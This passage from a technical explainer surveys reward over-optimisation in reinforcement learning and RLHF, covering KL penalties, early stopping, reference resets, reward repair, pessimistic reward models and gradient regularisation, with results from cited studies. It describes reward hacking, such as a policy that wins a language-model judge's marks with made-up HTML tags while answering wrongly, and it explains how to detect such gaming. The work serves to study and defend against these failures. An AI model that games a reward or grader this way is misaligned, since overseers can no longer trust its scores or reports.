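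Giving unlabelled entries a reward of zero often works better than predicting their rewards with a model trained on the labelled entries. In a medium-sized maze, a simulated four-legged robot scored 82.7 with zero rewards for unlabelled entries, 17.2 with only the labelled data and 0.0 with predicted rewards. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the model predicts too high a reward for some behaviour and the policy learns to favour it, whereas zero, the lowest possible reward, is never too high.

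*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes a less drastic approach. The researchers give each unlabelled entry a cautious reward estimate, chosen to lie at or below the true value with a set probability, such as 95%. Their motivating problem is adjusting electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, where a device records neural signals every second but a score for slowness of movement arrives only every 120 seconds. They report that their policy achieved a higher cumulative reward for patients.

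Such an estimate accounts for a shortage of labels, but not for labels that are consistently wrong. If every labelled example of D has a reward of 10, the rewards don't vary, so a lower bound calculated from their spread is also 10. Giving unlabelled examples of D a reward of zero would be safer.

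## Setting how far the policy may move

Every method described so far requires someone to choose a setting, such as q, n, β or a budget in nats. The policy barely improves on the demonstrator if the limit is too tight, and finds the exploit if it is too loose. In the four-action example, the KL penalty helped only when β was above about 5. Theory gives a formula for the weight of the chi-squared penalty on occupancy, but the formula depends on the correlation between the training reward and the true reward, which nobody can measure directly. Developers therefore choose the setting by experiment, which requires a substitute for the true reward.

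### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the stand-in. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

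The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy in nats, two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- for best-of-n sampling, d(a − b d)
- for reinforcement learning, d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores fell later and more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

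Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues plot their constants without listing the values, so the values used here, a = 1 and b = 0.4, are only illustrative. With them, reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^1.5 = 4.48, or d² = 20 nats, with a gain of 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.8 standard deviations of gold score. With b = 0.3, the peak would be at 106 nats, so a small error in the constants can put the estimated peak far from the true one.

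Fortunately, the curves are fairly flat near the top. If x is the distance d divided by its value at the peak, the gain as a share of the peak gain is x(1 − ln x) for reinforcement learning and x(2 − x) for best-of-n:

| KL compared with the peak | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 68% | 53% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
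| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| Ten times | −48% | −368% |

If these curves hold, stopping too early is much better than stopping too late. A policy stopped at a tenth of the ideal KL keeps most of the gain from reinforcement learning, while one trained to ten times the ideal is worse than the policy it started from.

One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the correct answer. The gold model is therefore flawed too, and the experiment does not measure how far its scores differ from what people want.

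### What the KL penalty did and did not change

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, policies that had moved the same KL distance still had about the same gold score, with or without the penalty. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, but did not measurably raise the gold score. It also made the policy settle sooner, which they compare to stopping training early.

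They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits each update, which slowed the drift from the starting policy even without an explicit penalty. The experiment therefore shows only that, in one set-up, a developer who could find the right moment to stop would have gained nothing by adding a penalty.

KL was also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning reached and passed the peak at a much higher KL than best-of-n did. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. A KL limit tuned for best-of-n is therefore little help in choosing one for reinforcement learning.

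### What later experiments found

The same shape appears when there is no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. The reinforcement learning curve fitted them well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. With loose limits, the best checkpoint often came after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, began to get worse soonest.

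How much distance is worth allowing should also depend on how much the developers know about the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons between responses and a budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than

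σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The two terms have separate causes. A policy that moves K nats can shift the average of a normal variable by at most σ√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the data can't identify anything better than the best of about 2pM random draws. Beyond K ≈ ln(2pM), more distance brings no further guaranteed benefit.

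If p = 1, the useful budget is 7.1 nats with 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats with 300,000. So 500 times as much data less than doubles the budget and raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The score grew roughly as √(ln M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses, but trained no policies. They also assumed that the comparisons reflect the true reward apart from random noise. If the raters share a bias, more comparisons make the proxy fit that bias more closely, and letting the policy move further as M grows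 becomes more dangerous.

A limit can also be much too tight. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories with an online form of DPO, in which a language model judges new pairs of the policy's stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold evaluator. They tried five values of β from 0.1 to 0.002, and the smallest, which constrains the policy least, did best. Its gold Elo rating (computed from pairwise contests) peaked at 1,122, at a KL of about 0.9 nats, while the largest β peaked at 357, at about 0.06 nats. Gold and proxy ratings rose together over this range, so these runs probably ended before the point where the gold rating would start to fall.

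In other runs from the same study, with a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, a 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smaller ones at about step 460, near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. The findings may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues measured the peak in nats rather than training steps. Either way, a number of steps that is safe for a small model may be too many for a large one.

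### Five ways to control the distance

The simplest control is a fixed coefficient β, as in the earlier examples. But β is expressed in units of reward, so a value that works well for one reward model may work badly for another with a different scale. The distance can also change abruptly with β. In the four-action example, halving β from 2 to 1 increases the optimal policy's distance from 0.26 to 5.0 nats.

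Developers can instead choose a target KL and let the coefficient adjust. Ziegler and colleagues used a rule of this kind in their early work on human feedback. After each batch it computes the relative error

e = (measured KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, β rises by 2%, and it doubles after about 35 such batches. The target means the same thing whatever the reward's scale. However, the rule reacts slowly to a sudden change, and it controls only the average distance. Kwa and colleagues' worry applies here: a policy held at a fixed KL can give up ordinary quality to pay for rarer and more extreme exploits.

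A hard budget limits how far the policy may move in each episode. Its advantage is clearest when the proxy overstates a reward by more than expected. When D's proxy reward was 100 instead of 10, a fixed β of 9 let the agent pick D 98% of the time. A budget of 0.004 nats, the distance that β = 9 allowed in the original problem, would hold this to about 0.5%, for a true reward of 1.40. The agent would still do worse than the demonstrator, whose true reward is 1.477, but not disastrously. However, a budget large enough for useful changes may also allow a harmful one, as it did for the teacher that learned to fall silent within 20 nats.

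With early stopping, developers save checkpoints during training, score each one with a judge that the training doesn't use, and keep the best. This doesn't penalise distance, but in Gao and colleagues' set-up it would have worked as well as a penalty. Early stopping depends entirely on the judge and on how often the developers consult it. In one of Raychev and colleagues' comparisons, a policy trained with a purpose-built reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy trained with the untrained version of the same judge. Someone who looked only at the final checkpoints would have concluded that training the judge had been a mistake.

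The fifth control, resetting the reference policy, loosens the limit as training goes on. Every so often, the current policy becomes the new reference and the penalty starts again from zero. This stops the penalty from dominating the reward late in training, when the policy has moved a long way. It also removes the fixed tie to the demonstrator. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so i full rounds lead to

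π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(i r(a)/β),

which is the optimum for a single round with the penalty β/i. In the four-action example, three rounds at the safe setting β = 9 are equivalent to β = 3, with a true reward of 1.31. Nine rounds are equivalent to β = 1, with a true reward of −15.4.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this equivalence but found that resets worked better than it suggests. They trained four models to write summaries and had a gold reward model compare the results with reference summaries:

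| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the first of these models, they also tried a range of weaker fixed penalties, and none did as well as the resets. They attribute this to long rounds leading training to flatter regions of the reward, where small changes in the policy matter less and the proxy is more accurate. On a second task, general instruction following, resets did slightly better than a fixed penalty for one model size and worse for the other two. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the task, and the theory gives no reason to expect resets to be safe if the policy can reach a large exploit in the proxy.

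Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers collected new human feedback and trained a fresh reward model in each of k equal rounds, the gold gain would become d(a − b ln d + b ln k). The peak would then be k times as far away and k times as high. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that distances add up across rounds, and they expect it to fail when k is large. The calculation doesn't apply to resetting only the reference, because that keeps the old reward model.

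### Human play in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy provides evidence from outside language modelling that the best setting lies between imitation and pure optimisation. Seven players move simultaneously and need one another's support to advance. In the "no-press" version they can't exchange messages, so each must infer the others' intentions from their moves.

In 2022, Jacob, Wu and colleagues published *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their agent searches for moves that maximise

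expected game score − λ × KL(agent's policy‖imitation of human players).

Here λ has the same role as β in the earlier formulas. In chess and Go, search with an intermediate penalty predicted human moves more accurately and played better than the imitation policy. In Diplomacy, it matched the imitation policy's accuracy and played much more strongly. One likely reason for these results is that strong human players also look ahead, which a network trained only to predict moves does imperfectly.

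The other extreme, training without any human data, does badly for a different reason. In 2021, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent entirely by self-play in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. It was superhuman in a two-player variant of Diplomacy. But success in the seven-player game depends on other people's habits, and there the agent learned a style of play incompatible with that of agents built from human data.

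Bakhtin and colleagues then combined the two approaches in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Their algorithm draws λ from a range of values instead of fixing it, so an agent can assume the other players stay close to human play while it optimises more freely. Two versions of the agent came first and third by Elo rating in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants.

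The game score in these experiments was the true reward. The self-play agent lacked knowledge of human conventions, and the penalty supplied it. So the results support an intermediate setting when a demonstrator's behaviour contains information that the reward leaves out, but they don't show that the same setting would keep an agent from exploiting a flawed reward.

### Training on automatically checked answers

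Many developers now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. Published recipes differ on whether to keep the KL penalty:

| Recipe | Penalty | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO (2025) | None | Reasoning models have to move far from the starting model |
| GLM-4.5 and Olmo (2025) | None | Allows larger departures from the starting model |
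| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0.001, with resets | Part of the standard algorithm |
| ProRL (2025) | Kept, with resets | Stability and continued exploration |
| Kimi (2025) | Kept | Stability |
| ReToolSQL (2026) | 0.005, falling to zero | Prevents an early collapse in variety |

DAPO is an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Its developers argue that the penalty suits training on human feedback, which aims to adjust a model's behaviour without changing it much, but that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will and should diverge from its starting point. They also base the reward on whether the final answer is correct, because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking. The descriptions of GLM-4.5, Olmo and Kimi come from Ackermann and colleagues.

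ProRL, a paper from Nvidia, counters that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models that start without any fine-tuning. The Nvidia team started with a model that could already reason coherently, and found that a penalty helped keep training stable over more than 2,000 steps. When progress stalled, they reset the reference policy.

DeepSeek replaced the reference every 400 steps while training R1-Zero, the version of its model trained by reinforcement learning alone. It treated less reliable rewards more cautiously. The final stage of training R1 lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used rewards from a learned preference model only in the last 400, because longer exposure led to reward hacking. It guarded against this by applying early stopping to that part of the reward.

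Some penalty coefficients are now so small that they hardly restrain the final policy. Raychev and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.00003 when training reasoning judges, which they rewarded for matching the gold model's verdict. Few developers rely on the penalty to guard against a wrong reward. In most of these recipes, they keep it for stability or variety, or drop it because they trust their checker.

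An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows when that trust is reasonable. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. In one condition, a rule compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other, a small language model saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy on test problems:

| Reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
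|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When the reward came from the rule, the penalty brought no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. When it came from the judge, the larger model trained without a penalty learned to get high marks from the judge while getting almost every answer wrong, and the penalty prevented this. Unpenalised models added needless brackets and made-up HTML tags to raise the judge's marks.

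Even an exact reward rule can steer training in an unwanted direction. On a harder set of problems, an unpenalised model kept its gains on the easiest questions after step 250, but its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. Running tests to check code is only as reliable as the tests. If an agent can pass them without solving the problem, the reward is again a flawed proxy, and a recipe with no penalty does not tie the agent to the reference policy.

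### Penalising only the doubtful rewards

A uniform penalty discourages all departures equally, including those that the proxy scores correctly. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying the penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. The paper studies image generators, where a typical proxy is whether software can read the requested words in the picture. Optimising that proxy alone produces legible text in noisy, unrealistic images.

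GARDO compares the proxy with two other reward models that it doesn't optimise. It scores each image by taking the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy and subtracting the average share that the image beats on the other two. An image that beats 95% of its batch on the proxy but 30% and 40% on the others scores 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest scores. It also resets the reference when the KL passes a threshold or after a set number of steps, and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest.

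The four-action example shows why this can help. Suppose the other reward models correctly rank D low, so that the agent pays the penalty only for choosing D. It can then move freely from A and B to C. If x is its probability of picking D, it maximises

10x + 3(1 − x) − βx ln(x/0.001).

At β = 9, the best x is 0.0008 and the true reward is 2.98, compared with 1.495 under the best uniform KL penalty. If the other models also overrate D, no penalty applies and the agent always picks D.

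The table shows results after 600 training steps on the text task. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that played no part in training:

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Uniform penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without the diversity term, β = 0.04 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
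| GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO learned the task as well as the unpenalised model and kept the original image quality. The selective penalty and the resets account for only part of this result, since without the diversity term the quality score fell below the starting model's. A second task tested whether images contained the right objects in the right arrangement. GARDO scored 0.95 on the proxy there, compared with 0.81 for the uniform penalty, but its HPSv3 score was 9.27, below the starting model's 9.70 and the uniform penalty's 10.17.

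He and colleagues also report good scores on Aesthetic and ImageReward, but these scores are weaker evidence than those on HPSv3 because the method uses the same two models to decide which images to penalise. The method needs models that make different mistakes from the proxy, and these are easier to obtain for pictures than for long reports or computer code.

### Checking a training run

RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes the usual pattern of failure, in which the training reward keeps climbing, so the run looks healthy, while other evaluations peak and decline. The metrics that training already produces are little help in noticing this, so a developer has to collect other evidence. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a DPO model's training loss, or its accuracy in predicting preferences, and the quality of what it wrote.

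**Checkpoints should be scored by a judge that training doesn't use.** People are the best judges, but a stronger model is cheaper. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% still has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Choosing the best of many checkpoints is a mild form of optimisation against the judge, so a second judge should assess the winner. Raychev and colleagues ran a check like this after their gold evaluator had favoured policies trained by judges that answered without reasoning, and a different model chose those policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

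**It helps to record the total KL for each episode.** As the silent teacher showed, an average per token can hide a complete change of behaviour, and an average over episodes can hide a change that occurs in only a few of them. The episodes with the largest log-ratios are therefore worth checking as well as the mean. A sudden rise in KL is a reason to investigate, but a low KL doesn't show that the policy is safe.

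**Reading samples, starting with the most suspicious, can reveal exploits that ratings miss.** In one run by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. The gold rating did not reveal this, but anyone who read a dozen stories would have noticed. Rare exploits are harder to find. In the four-action example with β = 9, the agent picks D 0.26% of the time, so 100 random samples have only a 23% chance of including it. Drawing 1,000 samples and reading the ten with the highest proxy reward raises the chance to 93%. In language models, signs of an exploit include strings of rare tokens and long, confident answers that are no more helpful.

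**The size of the updates may help reveal reward hacking.** In Ackermann and colleagues' run with the language-model judge, the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the reward pushes the policy to change, rose as reward hacking began. They caution that the norm may stay low if the exploit lies in a broad, flat region of the reward.

Pan and colleagues proposed comparing the policy with a trusted one because the sudden collapses in true reward came with little warning in the earlier trend. Their detectors were too unreliable to be the only basis for passing or failing a policy, but a detector can still help people choose which checkpoints to examine first.

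These checks need repeating whenever the agent becomes more capable, even if the reward and the penalty stay the same. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, letting the cars control their acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the true reward also tended to fall when more testing gave the agent better information about infections.

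## Correcting the reward instead of holding the policy back

Most of the safeguards so far restrain the policy and leave the reward unchanged, so their results depend on how good the demonstrator is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the main objection to this approach, which is that if the reference policy is weak, a strong penalty keeps the agent weak too, while a lighter one lets it exploit the proxy again. Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic results fit this pattern, since even the best penalty there produced a policy only modestly better than one that imitated governments.

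A weaker demonstrator in the four-action example shows why tuning can't solve the problem. Suppose it picks A 90% of the time, B 9.8%, and C and D 0.1% each, for an average true reward of 1.08. C and D are equally rare and D has the higher proxy reward, so a method that uses only rarity and proxy reward has no reason to prefer C. The best quantiliser, with q = 0.1, picks B 98% of the time and earns 1.79. Reducing q to 0.002 makes it pick C half the time, but it picks D the other half and earns −8.5. If someone lowered D's proxy reward below 3, an unrestrained agent would always pick C and earn 3.

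### Repairing the proxy with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), keeps the designers' proxy and learns a correction g to add to it. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, with no limit on its distance from the reference policy.
2. Run both policies and ask people which run they prefer in each pair.
3. Fit g to all the preferences collected so far.
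4. Add g to the original proxy and start again.

The correction minimises

preference error + λ₁ × (average g² of both runs, where the proxy ranked the pair correctly) + λ₂ × (average g² of the preferred run, where it ranked the pair wrongly).

The first term makes the repaired reward agree with people's choices. The second term discourages changes where the proxy reward was already right. The third favours fixing a wrong ranking by lowering the reward of the worse run instead of raising that of the better one.

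The example shows why the third term matters. The first agent picks D, and people prefer the demonstrator's usual choice, A. Raising A's reward above 10 would fit this preference, but the next agent would then copy the demonstrator's mediocre choice. PBRR tends to lower D's reward below A's instead, so the next agent picks C. People prefer C to A, and the proxy already gives C a higher reward, so no further correction is needed.

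The method can also stop too early. Suppose C's true reward were only 1.5 and the demonstrator always picked A. The agent would settle on C, which beats A, and nobody would compare C with B, which is worth 2.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. By then, people have compared the agent's runs with the reference policy's. The agent's runs are the best possible under the repaired reward, which agrees with every comparison, so people must have judged them at least as good. The proof requires two conditions that real raters won't meet: error-free judgements of how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour, and comparisons of every pair of runs the two policies can produce.

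The tests used the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and a harder version of the tomato gridworld. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons, which the researchers generated from the true reward with some random error. PBRR matched or beat every alternative in all four environments. Over nine random seeds, its advantage over each other method that learned from comparisons was statistically significant in at least one round in every environment except traffic.

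One alternative was PPO on the uncorrected proxy with an occupancy penalty. The penalty was well tuned, because the researchers chose its divergence type and weight using the true reward. PBRR still did better, but it also received hundreds or thousands of comparisons that the penalised agent did not. The result is therefore good evidence that feedback can overcome the limits of a weak reference policy, but weaker evidence about what to do when feedback is unavailable. PBRR also had a little help from the true reward, because the researchers chose the correction's learning rate and network size partly using runs from an agent trained on it.

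PBRR depends very little on demonstrations. Its performance was largely unchanged when a randomly initialised policy replaced the usual reference policy, since the reference only has to provide a useful contrast. PBRR depends much more on the proxy reward, and it did not reach near-optimal performance in the gridworld when it started from a random reward function. It works best when the proxy's errors are overestimates. It also repaired proxies that undervalued good behaviour, though this sometimes took more comparisons.

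PBRR can correct an exploit that nobody foresaw, but only after an agent has carried it out and a rater has recognised it. Letting an agent carry out an exploit is acceptable in a simulator but may not be in a hospital. Raters can also miss an exploit, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the object, and simulated raters who know the true reward can't test whether human raters would notice. Exploits can also appear after the repair. In the insulin task, performance eventually deteriorated when the researchers trained a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair. They suggest training the new policy for the same number of steps as were used during the repair.

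### Lowering the scores of doubtful answers

Collecting new comparisons is expensive. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, work with a fixed set and retrain the reward model to be cautious about answers the data say little about. Their method, PET, resembles the offline algorithm ATAC, which judges each policy by an unfavourable estimate that still fits the data. PET looks for the reward model that minimises

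(average score of best-of-n answers − average score of the reference policy's answers) + w × (error in predicting people's choices).

At each step, PET finds the current reward model's best-of-n answer and lowers that answer's score relative to an answer from the reference policy. The last term limits this, because lowering the score of an answer that people preferred makes the reward model worse at predicting their preferences. A larger w therefore makes the reward model less pessimistic.

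Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with a billion parameters and n = 64. They then trained policies with PPO on the ordinary and pessimistic reward models. A larger language model compared the results with human-written summaries:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
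| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |

Without a penalty, pessimism raised the win rate from 7.2% to 40.8%. The resulting policy was 114 nats from the reference, which shows that a policy can move very far from demonstrated behaviour and still write acceptable summaries. A developer who treated that distance as proof of reward hacking would have rejected this policy.

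The pessimistic policy's advantage over the policy trained on the ordinary reward with a penalty is much less clear. Their win rates differ by 0.6 percentage points, or 0.9 when averaged over two random seeds, although the judge preferred the pessimistic policy's summaries in 57.2% of direct comparisons. Xu and colleagues list only one penalty weight, 0.05, so a better-tuned penalty might have closed the gap. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the pessimistic policy scored 98.3% and the penalised one 91.8%. The two-seed averages were 96.1% and 92.0%, and the pessimistic policy's score varied more between seeds.

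They prove that, given enough comparisons, best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover. The theorem doesn't extend to the PPO policy in the table, because a best-of-64 policy is at most 3.2 nats from the model it samples from and the PPO policy is 114 nats away.

The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the true reward and that people's choices follow it, apart from random noise. PET is therefore designed for errors that come from too little data. If no comparison includes D, PET can lower D's score without making the predictions worse. But if raters consistently preferred D to C because D looked good, lowering D's score would make the predictions worse, so the error would tend to remain.

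PET can lower the score of an exploit that nobody has noticed, if the exploit appears in sampling. With n = 64 samples per prompt, an answer that the starting model gives once in a thousand attempts appears for about 6% of prompts. An answer that it gives once in a million attempts appears for about one prompt in 16,000, so protection against it would depend on the reward model generalising from other answers. PET still relies on demonstrations, because it measures every score against a reference policy trained to imitate human summaries.

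### Steering training towards flat regions of the reward

Gradient regularisation leaves the reward model as it is and changes how the policy climbs it. Ackermann and colleagues argue that an exploit is often a narrow peak, where a small change such as an extra bracket greatly alters the score. They therefore train the policy to maximise

average proxy reward − λ × (length of its gradient)²,

where the gradient measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's parameters change. The second term favours broad, flat maxima over narrow peaks.

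Their argument that flat regions are more accurate assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards. If the proxy gives two similar answers very different scores, it must then be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose the true rewards of similar answers never differ by more than 0.1, but one sampled pair in ten consists of similar answers whose proxy rewards differ by more than 2. With σ as the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred, the reward model's prediction error must exceed the minimum by at least

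2 × [σ(2) − σ(0.1)]² × 0.1 = 0.025.

A flatter maximum makes such pairs rarer but does not address other sources of error. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so it applies to language models only by analogy. The experiments give the analogy some support. With strong regularisation, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers than it had been at the start of training. The researchers did not observe this with a KL penalty or with reference resets.

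The extra computation is modest. The algorithm calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, recalculates the gradient with the same answers, and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one set of experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

The table compares the results with those of a KL penalty. The figures for instructions are win rates against reference answers, and those for school mathematics are test accuracies:

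| Task and source of reward | Model size | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, learned reward | 0.5B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| | 1.5B | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| | 3B | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, rule | 0.5B | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | 1.5B | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 0.5B | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| | 1.5B | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The first three rows are the fairest test because Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty for them. They tried five penalty weights for each of the smaller models and two for the largest, and gradient regularisation beat the penalty by 1.6 to 6.4 points. They did not tune the penalty for mathematics, where the gaps are largest, so a poor choice of weight may explain some of that advantage. They didn't tune the strength of the gradient regularisation for mathematics either, but they did try two learning rates with it.

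Gradient regularisation also beat the KL penalty in two repeats of the whole procedure for the 1.5B model, each with a different starting model and reward model. It lost to reference resets, 40.2% to 42.4%, with the most accurate reward model, so it seems most useful when the reward model is poor. It doesn't make a poor reward as good as a reliable one, since the larger mathematics model reached 67.8% with the judge and 75.7% with the rule.

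Gradient regularisation needs no demonstrations beyond those used to train the starting model, and nobody has to anticipate the exploit. But it works only if the exploit is a narrow peak in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method may favour a maximum that is flat but wrong, and that a low gradient would then be falsely reassuring. They did not observe this, but their tasks all involved short answers to a single prompt. Blocking the highway ramp is plausibly such a maximum, since the car could stop a metre earlier or later and still keep the traffic moving.

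### Aiming for the reward that demonstrations earn

All of these methods still look for the highest reward they can find. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a target instead. For each prompt, they score a human demonstration with the reward model and train the agent to maximise

−(reward of the agent's answer − reward of the demonstration)².

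An answer that scores far above the demonstration now does as badly as one that scores equally far below it. In the original four-action example, the demonstrator's average proxy reward is 1.507. B's reward of 2 is the closest to that average, so the agent always picks B. This does better than the demonstrator and avoids D, but the agent has no reason to pick C, which is worth 3.

The method assumes that the reward model scores good human work roughly correctly and makes errors mainly at higher scores. It doesn't require the agent to behave like the demonstrator, so if a fifth action had a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true reward of −20, the agent would choose it every time.

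Rita and colleagues first used a reward that is easy to exploit, the average log-probability that a frozen language model assigns to the text. An agent trained to maximise it wrote repetitive text, to which the frozen model assigned a much higher probability than it did to human writing. An agent trained to match the score of Wikipedia passages stayed close to that score, even in texts much longer than those used in training. The naturalness of its writing, as rated by a separate model, rose from 0.20 to 0.32.

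On summaries of Reddit posts, they compared the method with a KL penalty whose weight they had tuned so that the agent's rewards matched those of the demonstrations:

| Summaries | Average reward | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 |
| Starting model | 0.45 | 115 |
| No penalty | 5.64 | 95 |
| Tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 |
| Matching the demonstrations' reward | 4.17 | 138 |
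| Matching their reward and length | 4.23 | 39 |

The method's main practical benefit is that it reached the demonstrations' reward without a search for the right penalty weight. Its summaries were only as good as those from the tuned penalty, with nearly identical ratings from a model acting as judge. The task was also a weak test of protection against over-optimisation, since the unpenalised agent's summaries got good ratings too. In the film review task, where maximising the reward ruined the writing, a penalty could match the demonstrations' rewards, but small changes in its weight drastically altered the agent's behaviour.

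Matching a score controls only what the score measures, so it does not rule out unforeseen exploits. The agent's summaries scored almost exactly like the human ones but were more than three times as long. The starting model was already too wordy, and nothing in the target discouraged this until the researchers noticed and added a second reward for brevity. A brevity reward with a tuned weight fixed the length about as well, at 50 tokens, but required a search to find the weight.

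The method depends on demonstrations more than the other three, because it needs one for every training prompt. Rita and colleagues suggest training a model to predict what a demonstration would score, but have not tested this.

### Combining a better reward with a nearby policy

Any of these four methods could also include a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Researchers have tested this combination for two of them, and in both cases it did worse than the reward correction alone.

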